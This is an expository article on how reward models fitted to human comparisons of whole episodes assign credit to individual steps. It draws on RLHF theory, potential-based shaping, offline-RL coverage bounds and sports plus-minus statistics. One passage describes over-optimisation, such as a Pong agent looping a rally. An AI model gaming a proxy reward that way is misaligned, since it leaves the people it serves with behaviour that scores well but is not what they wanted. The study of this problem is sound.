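# How reward models trained on episode comparisons misassign credit to individual steps

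## How a verdict on a whole episode becomes a reward for each step

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called a reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. An episode is one complete run of behaviour, made up of steps. A step is one action in one situation, such as a robot's movement, a token (a word or part of a word) from a language model, or a single turn of an agent that uses software tools.

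In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An engineer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted. People can still recognise the better of two attempts, so researchers show them pairs of episodes, ask which is better, and fit a function that reproduces the answers. Each answer is a verdict, and the function is a reward model. The whole method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release.

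A person judges a whole episode, but the agent has to learn which steps to repeat. Some procedure therefore has to assign each step credit, which is the share of the episode's result attributed to that step. A reward model can predict people's verdicts accurately and still credit the wrong steps.

### Two episodes and one verdict

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. In episode 1 it grips the cup by the handle and sets it on the shelf. In episode 2 it grips the cup by the rim and drops it. A person watches both and prefers episode 1. A reward model assigns a number, the step reward, to each of the four steps, and the sum of the step rewards in an episode is its return. Here are two reward models that differ in every single step reward:

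| Step | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1: grips the handle | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Episode 1: sets the cup on the shelf | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| **Return of episode 1** | **1.5** | **1.5** |
| Episode 2: grips the rim | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Episode 2: drops the cup | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Return of episode 2** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |

To connect these numbers with the verdict, researchers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write *P* for the probability that the person prefers episode 1, and *r(s, a)* for the step reward of action *a* in situation *s*. The Bradley–Terry model on summed rewards is then

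$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)$$

The left side is the log-odds of preferring episode 1. It is zero when the person is equally likely to choose either episode and positive when they are more likely to choose episode 1. The right side is the difference between the two returns. In the example, this difference is 2.0, so the odds are about 7.4 to 1 and *P* is about 0.88.

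Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the verdicts people actually gave come out as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

$$L=-\sum\bigl[\mu\log P+(1-\mu)\log(1-P)\bigr]$$

*μ* is 1 if the person chose episode 1, 0 if they chose episode 2, and one half for a tie. In the cup example, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the person had preferred the dropped cup, the loss would have been about 2.13, and training would have pushed the returns strongly toward favoring that episode.

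Models A and B have the same loss, although A gives most of the credit to how the episode ended and B gives most of it to how the robot held the cup. This verdict gives no reason to favour either model. If each step's reward were a free parameter, the derivative of the loss would have the same size for every step (1 − *P*, or 0.12 in the example), so training would raise the rewards in the preferred episode equally and lower those in the other episode equally. To separate the effects of the grip and the ending, we need either other comparisons in which they vary separately, such as one that includes a handle grip followed by a fall, or an assumption built into the reward function.

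A smaller ambiguity is that the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards. Adding 5 to every step reward leaves the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero.

### Three uses of the learned reward

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from comparisons, an existing method, to deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy and the reward model are both neural networks. The agent acted and trained on the current step rewards while people compared pairs of clips from its behaviour and the reward model was refitted to all verdicts so far. Each clip was a segment of consecutive steps from an episode, one to two seconds long. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human verdicts brought the agent close to what it achieved with the true reward.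 Atari games took 5,500 verdicts and gave more mixed results. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 verdicts that took less than an hour to give.

The most direct way to use a reward model is to train the policy on its number for each step, unchanged. This remains the normal practice in robotics and games. Muslimani, Du and colleagues write in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) that most methods in the field still follow the 2017 formulation closely. They propose a different loss that still compares returns, and test it on a simulated moon landing, two standard robotics tasks and the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

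Christiano and colleagues tried having people compare single frames on the robotics tasks and found that this would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same result. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was going on. Comparing whole segments therefore saves human time, but it leaves open how to divide the verdict among the steps.

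Developers of language models mostly use the learned reward differently. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that although the Bradley–Terry model can be written as a sum over tokens, in the classic procedure developers fit one score to the whole response and assign it to the last token. The earlier tokens get only a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The training algorithm still updates the policy token by token, so something else has to distribute the score across the tokens.

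Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, assigns credit to tokens using a value function, a second network that estimates the final score from the text so far. A token's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same situation. *OPPO* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, this equals the change in value from just before the token to just after it. For example, if a policy solves an algebra problem in 40 per cent of its attempts and a correct answer scores 1, the starting value is 0.4. Restating the problem leaves the value at 0.4, a good substitution raises it to 0.9, and finishing correctly brings it to 1. These steps receive credits of 0, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6, the final score minus the starting value. That total is fixed, but its division among the steps depends on how often the policy succeeds from each point, not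 on a human verdict on the substitution.

How well real value functions do this is debated, according to Zhang (2026) in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the value function, samples several responses to the same prompt, and gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on how the response scored relative to its group. Zhang considers this crude but workable for shorter outputs. Responses range from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics to over 30,000 for competition problems, and agents that use tools may take 10 to 100 turns. In an episode that long, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The final score in such training often comes from an automatic checker rather than people, which removes doubts about the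 verdict but not the problem of dividing it among steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason credit assignment in reasoning models remains an active research problem.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model itself so that preferred responses become more probable, relative to a frozen reference copy, than rejected ones. The reward is implicit in the change of probability. Because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum, as *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out:

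$$r(x,y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *π* the trained model, *π*ref the reference copy and *β* a constant that sets the scale. Each term is a token's implied reward, and the loss compares two sums of these terms, as in the cup example. Rafailov and colleagues show that, at the optimum, a term equals the token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward, which makes it an advantage rather than a reward for that step alone.

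They also checked whether the implied rewards identify the right tokens. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implied rewards changed at the tokens with the errors and hardly anywhere else. The result is encouraging, and they present it as qualitative evidence that warrants a large-scale study. But this is an easy case because each error is confined to a word or two. A harder test would be a plan that fails because of a reasonable-looking choice made twenty turns earlier.

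### Plus-minus, for readers who know no sport

Christiano and colleagues likened their rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. But an episode has many steps, so it is more like a sports team than a single chess player. A team wins or loses as a whole, and analysts have worked for decades on how to divide the credit among its members.

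In basketball, each team has five players on the court, and coaches swap players in and out throughout the game. The simplest measure of a player is raw plus-minus, which is the points the team scores while that player is on the court minus the points it concedes. If the team scores 12 and concedes 7 during that time, the player gets +5, and so does every teammate who was on the court throughout.

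Real figures show this weakness. *Lecture 4*, from Deshpande's 2025 course notes, computes raw plus-minus for the 2024–25 NBA season. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the league's most valuable player, comes first with +888. Three of his teammates are also in the top ten. Luguentz Dort, known mainly for his defending, is second in the league, and Isaiah Joe, who mostly started games on the bench, is third. They may be good players, but much of their plus-minus comes from sharing the court with Gilgeous-Alexander.

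Statisticians call such a figure a marginal effect because it reflects both the player and whatever tends to come with that player. Gramacy, Taddy and Tian (2015) illustrate this in *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression* by imagining that they join a professional ice hockey team and always play alongside its star defender, Duncan Keith. His plus-minus would fall, and theirs would be far better than they deserved. An analyst wants the partial effect, which is the player's contribution with the other players held constant.

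The economist Dan Rosenbaum published a way to estimate it for basketball. Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, cut each game into units of play without substitutions, now usually called stints, during which the same ten people stay on the court. Two seasons gave him more than 60,000 stints each. For every stint he coded each player in the league as 1 if playing for the home team, −1 if playing for the away team, and 0 if not on the court. Then he ran a regression, a procedure that finds the player ratings which best reproduce the results:

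$$Y_i=\alpha_0+\alpha_{h_1}+\dots+\alpha_{h_5}-\alpha_{a_1}-\dots-\alpha_{a_5}+\varepsilon_i$$

*Y* is the home team's scoring margin in stint *i*, per 100 possessions (a possession is one team's turn with the ball). The *α* terms with *h* and *a* are the ratings of the five home and five away players, *α*₀ is the advantage of playing at home, and *ε* is chance. This method is called adjusted plus-minus (APM). *Adjusted Plus-Minus* (Ilardi, 2007) compares it to how an epidemiologist separates the risks of smoking, asbestos and radon in people exposed to more than one of them.

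In Deshpande's data, Dort ranks second in the league before the adjustment. After it, he rates only 1.9 points per 100 possessions above a fringe player, while Gilgeous-Alexander rates 10.3 above. Kevin Garnett ranked first on Rosenbaum's list, at 19.3 points better than the average player, though Rosenbaum warned that the ratings were noisy.

APM's zero point is undetermined for the same reason as the reward model's. Every stint has five players on each side, so adding 5 to all ratings changes no prediction. A rating on its own would describe removing a player without a replacement, which never happens. Only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful. It is the change in expected margin when one replaces the other. Deshpande sets the zero point by treating all players with fewer than 250 minutes of play as a single baseline.

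### The same equation on the ice

Ice hockey brings the parallel closer still. Each side normally has six players on the ice, including a goalkeeper, and goals are rare. Jensen gave the consequence in *Measuring Player Contributions in Hockey*, an article for the magazine *Chance*: with so few goals, it makes more sense to model the odds of which team scored than to run a linear regression on totals. Gramacy, Jensen and Taddy (2013), in *Estimating Player Contribution in Hockey with Regularized Logistic Regression*, did so for 18,154 goals and 1,467 players over four seasons. For each goal *i*, with *q* the probability that the home team scored it,

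$$\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}=\alpha+\beta_{h_1}+\dots+\beta_{h_6}-\beta_{a_1}-\dots-\beta_{a_6}$$

Each *β* is a player's effect. This equation has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model on summed rewards, because both set the log-odds equal to one sum minus another.

| Ice hockey | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| A player | A step |
| A player's effect, *β* | A step reward |
| One team's line-up on the ice | An episode |
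| The sum of the line-up's effects | The return |
| A goal for one side or the other | A verdict for one episode or the other |

The intercept *α*, which represents the home team's advantage, is the only term with no counterpart in the standard reward-learning model. Its counterpart would represent a habit of choosing whichever clip comes first. Player effects and step rewards change the odds in the same way. A player with an effect of 0.5 multiplies the odds that a goal went to his own team by about 1.65, and a step with a reward of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favour of its episode by the same factor.

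Basketball's APM has the same right-hand side as the hockey model, but its left-hand side is a margin instead of a yes-or-no result. Christiano and colleagues tested a similar change in reward learning. They replaced the verdict with a segment's true total reward and fitted the step rewards to those totals by squared error. Comparisons worked much better than totals on the robotics tasks, and neither was consistently better on Atari.

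Evidence from sport applies to reward models because both use this equation, whether or not hockey players resemble robot movements. As long as each step has its own free parameter, data that show only which side came out ahead can establish as much about a sum of step rewards as about a sum of player effects.

### Where the comparison breaks

That last condition usually fails. The hockey model has a separate coefficient for each player, but a reward model computes all step rewards with one neural network, so a verdict that raises the reward for one handle grip also raises it for similar-looking grips. The network needs this sharing because most situations never recur exactly. If two steps always occur together in one set of episodes, the sharing can help separate their credit when a step similar to one of them occurs alone elsewhere. It can also give credit to a similar-looking step that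 doesn't deserve it.

Sports analysts also have to work with the games that were played. Gramacy, Taddy and Tian describe an experiment that would determine Duncan Keith's value, in which he plays with randomly chosen teammates and random line-ups play whenever he rests, but no coach would agree to it. A reinforcement learner can produce new episodes whenever someone is willing to judge them, and in a simulator it could try the handle grip with every possible ending. In practice, though, the current policy generates the new episodes, so they fall short of a randomised experiment.

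The remaining difference makes errors in reward learning more serious. Players in a sport would play much the same way without ratings, but a policy trains to maximise its step rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the fitting procedure makes the reward model good at comparing episodes, but an agent then uses it for a different purpose, which may lead to a worse policy. If one kind of step has too high a reward, the policy will learn to take it more often. Lambert attributes over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the behaviour has stopped improving, to the reward being at best a proxy for what people want. Christiano and colleagues saw a case of it when they collected all verdicts at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same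 rally endlessly.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters which steps get the credit. Some think only the episode totals need to be right, because a policy that maximises correct returns will behave well however the credit is divided within the episode. Others think the division matters and can be recovered from verdicts by adding assumptions, for instance that only a few steps count. The most sceptical think assumptions cannot replace missing evidence, so people should either judge the steps directly (process supervision) or leave the episode's score undivided. These groups disagree on five questions: whether comparisons can distinguish steps that occur together; whether credit follows the step or the circumstances in which it appears; whether regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimates towards a default value, corrects the credit or only moves the error; whether people's verdicts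 are sums of step values; and whether misplaced credit harms the policy that trains on it.

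## The view that only episode totals need to be right

If two reward models give the same return to every possible episode, they rank all policies in the same order, even if they assign the reward to different steps. This supports the view that credit within an episode doesn't matter, but nobody can check a reward model on every possible episode. The comparisons cover only recorded episodes, and a policy in training soon produces others. The argument therefore also has to show, which is harder, that a reward model that gets the recorded returns right will get the new ones right.

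### Moving reward without changing the best policy

One way of moving reward between steps is always safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from any function Φ that gives each situation a number, its potential. To the reward of each step they add the potential of the situation it leads to and subtract the potential of the situation it starts from:

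$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping adds *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each step. Here *s* is the current situation, *s′* is the next one, Φ assigns each situation a number called its potential, and the discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 1, each step adds the potential of the situation it enters, and the next step subtracts it. If the end of an episode has potential zero, the return changes only by −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same for every episode that starts there.

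The robot example now has three steps: the robot grips the cup, carries it, and lets go. The true reward is 1 for a cup on the shelf and 0 for everything else. The potentials are deliberately bad. Holding the cup by the rim has a potential of 2 at the table and 1 at the shelf, holding it by the handle has a potential of 0 at the table and 0.5 at the shelf, and the start and the end have a potential of 0.

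| Step | True reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1: grips the handle | 0 | 0 |
| Episode 1: carries the cup | 0 | 0.5 |
| Episode 1: sets the cup on the shelf | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Return of episode 1** | **1** | **1** |
| Episode 2: grips the rim | 0 | 2 |
| Episode 2: carries the cup | 0 | −1 |
| Episode 2: drops the cup | 0 | −1 |
| **Return of episode 2** | **0** | **0** |

The largest reward in the table now goes to the bad grip, but the robot loses those 2 points over the next two steps. A policy that maximises the return therefore still grips the handle, while one that maximised only the next reward would grip the rim. So the argument holds only if the training method takes the rest of the episode into account.

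Reward models A and B from the earlier cup example differ in just this way. A potential of 1.1 for holding the handle and −0.7 for holding the rim turns every step reward of A into that of B. The same behaviour is therefore best under both models, provided that the situation at the second step includes how the robot is holding the cup. If it doesn't, dropping the cup earns the same reward after either grip. The two recorded episodes still have the same returns under both models, but A and B rank the other two in opposite orders. A handle grip followed by a drop has a return of −0.4 under A and 1.4 under B, and a rim grip followed by a success has 1.4 under A and −0.4 under B.

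Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, any change to the rewards other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy look best. They traced some well-known bugs in hand-made rewards to additions that weren't potential-based. A bonus of 0.1 each time a robot picks up a cup would have this problem, because the robot could earn it forever by repeatedly picking the cup up and putting it down. With a potential-based bonus, the robot would lose the 0.1 each time it put the cup down.

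Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole episodes leave only two ambiguities in the reward function. These are potential-based shaping in which all starting situations have the same potential, and the reward for transitions that no episode can reach. Neither affects the best policy in that environment. If people can compare fragments of any length, the shaping ambiguity also disappears, because they can then compare a single step with an empty fragment.

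This is a strong result for the view, but it depends on perfect data, and no real record contains all possible episodes. When a judge compares every pair many times, the frequency of each choice shows how large the difference in return is. This works only if the judge sometimes makes mistakes and the noise follows the assumed formula exactly, because a judge who never made mistakes would reveal only which return is larger. The unreachable transitions also become a problem if someone uses the reward model in an environment where the agent can reach them.

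### From recorded episodes to new ones

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make the strongest case for totals when the data are finite. They study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed record of past episodes and cannot produce more. In one version of the problem, the record includes the true reward of every step. In the other, it includes only each episode's total, *R*. Their method for the second version is ordinary least squares. Among a set of candidate reward functions, it selects the one whose returns come closest to the recorded totals:

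$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\sum_{(\tau,R)}\bigl(r(\tau)-R\bigr)^2$$

where *τ* is an episode and *r(τ)* its return under *r*. The learner fits this function on half of the record, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

How well this works depends on coverage, and there are two ways to measure it. Write *π* for the new policy, *π*off for the policy that produced the record, and Pr, with a policy as its subscript, for the probability that this policy produces something. State-action coverage compares the policies one step at a time, and trajectory coverage compares them on whole episodes:

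$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{\mathrm{Pr}_{\pi}(a\text{ in }s\text{ at step }h)}{\mathrm{Pr}_{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(a\text{ in }s\text{ at step }h)},\qquad C_{\mathrm{traj}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{\mathrm{Pr}_{\pi}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Pr}_{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}(\tau)}$$

High values are bad because they mean the new policy often does something that is rare in the record. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions each, the recorded policy tosses a coin at every step, and the new policy always takes the first action. The new policy takes that action twice as often as the recorded policy at each step, so *C*sa is 2. But the recorded policy produces the new policy's whole episode only once in 2²⁰ attempts, so *C*traj is about a million.

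If the record includes step rewards, state-action coverage is usually enough, because the learner can get each step nearly right. With only episode totals, the learner might seem to need trajectory coverage. Large errors at single steps could cancel in every recorded episode, but they would no longer cancel under a new policy that combined the steps differently.

Jia and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under their assumptions. Their central tool is the Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. For any function *f* of single steps, with *f(τ)* as its sum over an episode of *H* steps,

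$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\bigl[f(\tau)^2\bigr]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C_{\mathrm{sa}}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}\bigl[f(\tau)^2\bigr]$$

The sign ≲ means "at most a constant times". Let *f* be the error in the learned step reward. If the errors nearly cancel over the episodes of the old policy, they also nearly cancel over those of the new one. How much the total error can grow under the new policy depends on state-action coverage instead of trajectory coverage.

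The old policy often visits certain situations, such as the robot standing at the shelf with the cup in its hand. Episodes reach this point by different routes, and the errors along those routes could add up to different sums. But the old policy chooses its next action from the current situation alone, so what it does next doesn't depend on the route, and every kind of ending follows every kind of route. If the sums before this point differed much, no ending could cancel all of them, and the model's totals for some recorded episodes would be visibly wrong. A good fit to the totals therefore requires the errors before a frequently visited situation to add up to nearly the same number on every route, and the errors after it to add up to nearly minus that number.

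That number works like a potential. The proof then shows that, at nearly all steps the old policy takes, the error in the step reward is close to the number for the next situation minus the number for the current one. The errors that remain after a good fit are therefore approximately potential-based shaping, so they also cancel when a new policy combines the steps differently. The exceptions are situations that the old policy rarely visits, and *C*sa limits how often the new policy can visit those.

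The theorem about reward learning follows. With *J(π)* as the policy's true average return, *n* as the number of recorded episodes, |*ℛ*| as the number of candidate reward functions and totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1,

$$\bigl|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\bigr|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. To halve the bound, a learner needs four times as many episodes. If the episodes become twice as long, it needs eight times as many for the same bound. The formula is no use for planning a real dataset, since the constant in the proof of the lemma is 7,425, but it does show that the need for data grows as a power of the length and not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that if training on step labels works better in practice, the likely reason is the algorithms and not a lack of information in the totals.

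The bound applies to a policy's average return and does not guarantee that any single step reward is right. It also requires the true reward function to be among the candidates. Because the learner fixes the reward model before it looks for a policy, the data must cover every policy it might choose. Jia and colleagues remove this last requirement with a pessimistic method, which evaluates each policy using an unfavourable reward function among those that fit the data. The data then has to cover only the best policy.

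For verdicts, Jia and colleagues replace least squares with the cross-entropy loss on Bradley–Terry probabilities. The resulting bound on the error in the difference between two episodes' returns has the same *H*^(3/2) and square root, multiplied by *V*e^(2*V*), where *V* is the largest possible return. The exponential part is about 55 for *V* = 2 and about 22,000 for *V* = 5. They attribute the exponential part to the Bradley–Terry model, not to their proof. When one episode is so much better that people choose it almost every time, their choices give little information about how much better it is.

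The same paper gives another reason to care less about finding the one true division of credit among steps. Many developers who have only final outcomes score each step by having a policy finish the task from there many times. Jia and colleagues show that if these scores estimate the policy's advantages, using them as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever policy finished the task. An advantage is a shaped reward with the value function as its potential. The credits of 0, 0.5 and 0.1 in the earlier algebra example come from this potential.

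The Q-function resembles the advantage function but is unsafe to use as a step reward. It is the expected total reward from a step onwards, without subtracting the value of the current situation, so adding up Q-values over an episode counts each later reward again at every step before it. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximises this sum falls at least a third of a point short of the best return. So even on this view, errors in step rewards matter when they change the ranking of whole episodes.

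### What the missing step labels cost

Jia and colleagues left open how much of the dependence on *H* is real and how much comes from their proof. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answer this for tasks in which the aim is the sum of the step rewards. (For tasks that count only if every step succeeds, they show that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with *H*.) Their algorithm learns a reward model and a value function together, and repeatedly improves the policy against a pessimistic choice of both. Its shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

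$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This looks worse than *H*^(3/2), but the scales differ. Ren and Xie let each step reward range from 0 to 1, so a return can be as large as *H*. On that scale the earlier bound becomes *H*^(5/2), and theirs is an improvement by a factor of √*H*. They use a sharper version of the lemma, which Yuan and colleagues proved in 2025 and in which *H* replaces *H*³.

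They also prove that no algorithm can do better than *H*²/√*n* in the worst case. A learner that sees only episode totals needs on the order of *H*⁴/*ε*² episodes to come within *ε* of the best return, while the known minimum with step rewards is on the order of *H*³/*ε*². The number of episodes needed therefore grows by a factor of *H* without step labels, so a learner may need about 50 times as many episodes when each has 50 steps.

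The task used to prove the lower bound has one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, and its state-action coverage is at most 2. The extra factor therefore comes from combining *H* rewards into one number, not from exploration, unknown dynamics or poor coverage.

Learning from episode totals takes *H* times as many episodes as learning from step labels, but the same number of labels. *H*³/*ε*² episodes with a label on every step contain *H*⁴/*ε*² labels, as do *H*⁴/*ε*² episodes with one label each. By this count a total is worth as much as a step label, and the added burden is running more episodes, which may be easy in a simulator but isn't with a robot or a patient.

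Ren and Xie extend the upper bound to verdicts, with the same *H*² and the same coverage, "up to preference model constants". One of these constants depends on the steepness *γ* of the Bradley–Terry curve (here not the discount factor) and on the largest possible return, *H*. With *γ* = 1, it multiplies the bound by about 210 for episodes of 10 steps and by about 31,000 for 20 steps. The reason is the same as for e^(2*V*) above. If *γ* shrinks in proportion to 1/*H*, so that the verdict between the best and the worst episode stays equally uncertain at any length, the multiplier grows only in proportion to *H*. The theorem for verdicts thus gives a polynomial bound when people remain unsure even about large differences in return, but not when long episodes make their choices nearly certain.

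### One policy or many

Both papers assume that a single policy produced the record and that this policy chooses each action from the current situation alone. Jia and colleagues define a policy as a mapping from situations to action probabilities, and their theorems suppose that every episode comes from one such policy. Ren and Xie also fix one behaviour policy of this kind. The proof above depends on this assumption, which allowed every ending to follow every route.

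Preference data often violate this condition. For instance, Christiano and colleagues collected human judgments throughout the agent's training, so their data combine behaviour from many policies. Even if no policy conditions on the past, an early action can still predict a later one in the pooled data because it gives evidence about which policy was acting.

A small example, which is not in either paper, shows the consequence. An episode has two steps, with one situation at each step and two actions, *a* and *b*. Half of the recorded episodes come from a policy that always takes *a*, and half from a policy that always takes *b*. Consider two sets of step rewards:

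| | Reward set 1 | Reward set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* at step 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *a* at step 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *b* at either step | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Return of (*a*, *a*), half of the record** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Return of (*b*, *b*), half of the record** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Return of (*a*, *b*), never recorded** | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| **Return of (*b*, *a*), never recorded** | **0.75** | **0.25** |

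Every recorded episode has a return of 0.5 under both sets, so both fit the totals perfectly, however many episodes the record contains. Verdicts can't distinguish the sets either, since both predict a 50% chance of each outcome for every pair of recorded episodes. But (*b*, *a*) is the best episode under set 1 and the worst under set 2, while (*a*, *b*) is the worst under set 1 and the best under set 2.

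The state-action coverage is excellent, since the record contains each action at each step half of the time and so no policy can have a *C*sa above 2. Yet no learner can do well on this pool, whereas more data would drive the error to zero if the theorems applied. The two returns of each possible episode add up to 1, so any policy's average returns under the two sets also add up to 1. The best policy for each set has an average return of 0.75, so any policy the learner chooses will fall at least 0.25 short under one of them.

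The guarantee that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged does not apply here. Turning set 1 into set 2 requires moving half a point from the second *a* to the first. A potential can do this only if the situations after *a* and after *b* differ, and in this example they are the same.

A single policy that tosses a coin at each step has the same state-action coverage of 2, but it produces all four episodes equally often. One exact total for (*a*, *b*) is then enough to determine which set is right.

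Zhan, Uehara and colleagues had already published a closely related example in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In its simplest form, there is again one situation and two actions. One recorded episode takes the second action only at the second-to-last step, and the other takes it only at the last step. Two possible reward functions differ only at these two steps. One gives 1 for the first action at both steps, and the other gives 1 for the second action at both. Each recorded episode totals 1 under either function, but the best episode takes the first action twice under one function and the second action twice under the other. From this they conclude that state-action coverage is not enough for learning from comparisons of episodes, even when the true reward is a sum over steps.

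This seems to contradict Jia and colleagues, and both claims are still made. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues as showing that trajectory coverage is essential. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over episodes. Any single policy that ignores the past and produces their two episodes would sometimes also produce the other combinations, which would reveal the answer.

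The theorems can still apply to a pool. Suppose a fraction *w* of its episodes comes from one policy that ignores the past. Squared errors are never negative, so the average squared error on that policy's episodes is at most 1/*w* times the average over the whole pool. The lemma then applies to that policy alone, with its own coverage divided by *w*. If half of the pool came from the coin-tossing policy, the effective coverage would be 2 divided by one half, or 4, and the guarantee would hold. In the example above, one policy never takes *b* and the other never takes *a*, so neither covers a mixed episode. The guarantee therefore depends on whether some policy in the pool covers the new behaviour by itself, and coverage by the pool as a whole can be misleading.

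Another way to make the assumption hold is to include the whole past in the situation. Any pool then behaves like a single policy, because the past contains whatever evidence there is of which policy was acting. Language models already work this way, since the situation is all the text so far. But with the past included, the situation after *a* differs from the situation after *b*, and the record contains no example of *b* being taken after *a*. The state-action coverage of (*a*, *b*) therefore rises from 2 to infinity. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of direct preference optimisation that, at the level of tokens, state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage, because the last situation contains the whole episode. Their improvement is for tasks such as robotics, where different pasts can lead to the same situation.

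For a language model, the guarantee therefore depends on how well the recorded responses cover whole new responses, and almost every response thousands of tokens long is new. The reward model has to generalize from one text to another, and whether it does so correctly depends on which reward functions it can represent. Zhan and colleagues include this in their measure of coverage, which can be far smaller than *C*traj when the class of reward functions is narrow. In the two-step example, a reward model that had to give an action the same reward at both steps would give *a* and *b* 0.25 each. It would fit every recorded total but be wrong about both mixed episodes, whichever of the two reward sets were true.

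## The view that a verdict can be divided by adding assumptions

Requiring the same reward at both steps gave a wrong answer in the two-step example, but a better-chosen requirement could have given the right one. Supporters of the second view accept that verdicts alone don't determine how to divide credit between steps, so they add an assumption based on what else they know or suspect about the task.

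In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) argue for adding assumptions because, when there are few verdicts, training selects more or less arbitrarily among the reward functions that fit. The argument is strong because assumptions are unavoidable. A network fitted to verdicts always divides them among the steps somehow, and the division depends partly on its architecture and random starting weights. An engineer who knows that most moves in a task don't matter has good reason to build that assumption in.

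### Credit for changing the prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced return decomposition in *RUDDER*, for tasks in which the true total is known but arrives only at the end. They assume that a step deserves credit if it changes a good prediction of the result. An LSTM, a type of network with a memory, reads the episode and predicts its return after every step. If *Ĝ*ₜ is the prediction after step *t*, that step receives

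$$\tilde r_t=\hat G_t-\hat G_{t-1}$$

with the prediction before the first step set to zero. Suppose the network predicts 0.6 after the robot grips the handle, still 0.6 after it carries the cup, and 1 after it sets the cup on the shelf. The credits are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. If the true return differs from the last prediction, the difference becomes an extra reward at the end. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives the training loss as the squared error of the final prediction plus a weighted term for the errors at every point along the way.

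In the ideal case, each prediction equals the expected return given the step just taken. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the expected sum of later rewards is then the same whichever step the agent takes. The agent can therefore learn what a step is worth by averaging its immediate rewards, without waiting for the end of the episode.

The last situation often contains everything needed to predict the result. If it shows the cup on the shelf, a network can predict the result without using the earlier steps, and the last step would get all the credit. The paper calls this "explaining away". To prevent it, the network receives the changes between consecutive steps instead of the full situations, so it has to store the earlier changes.

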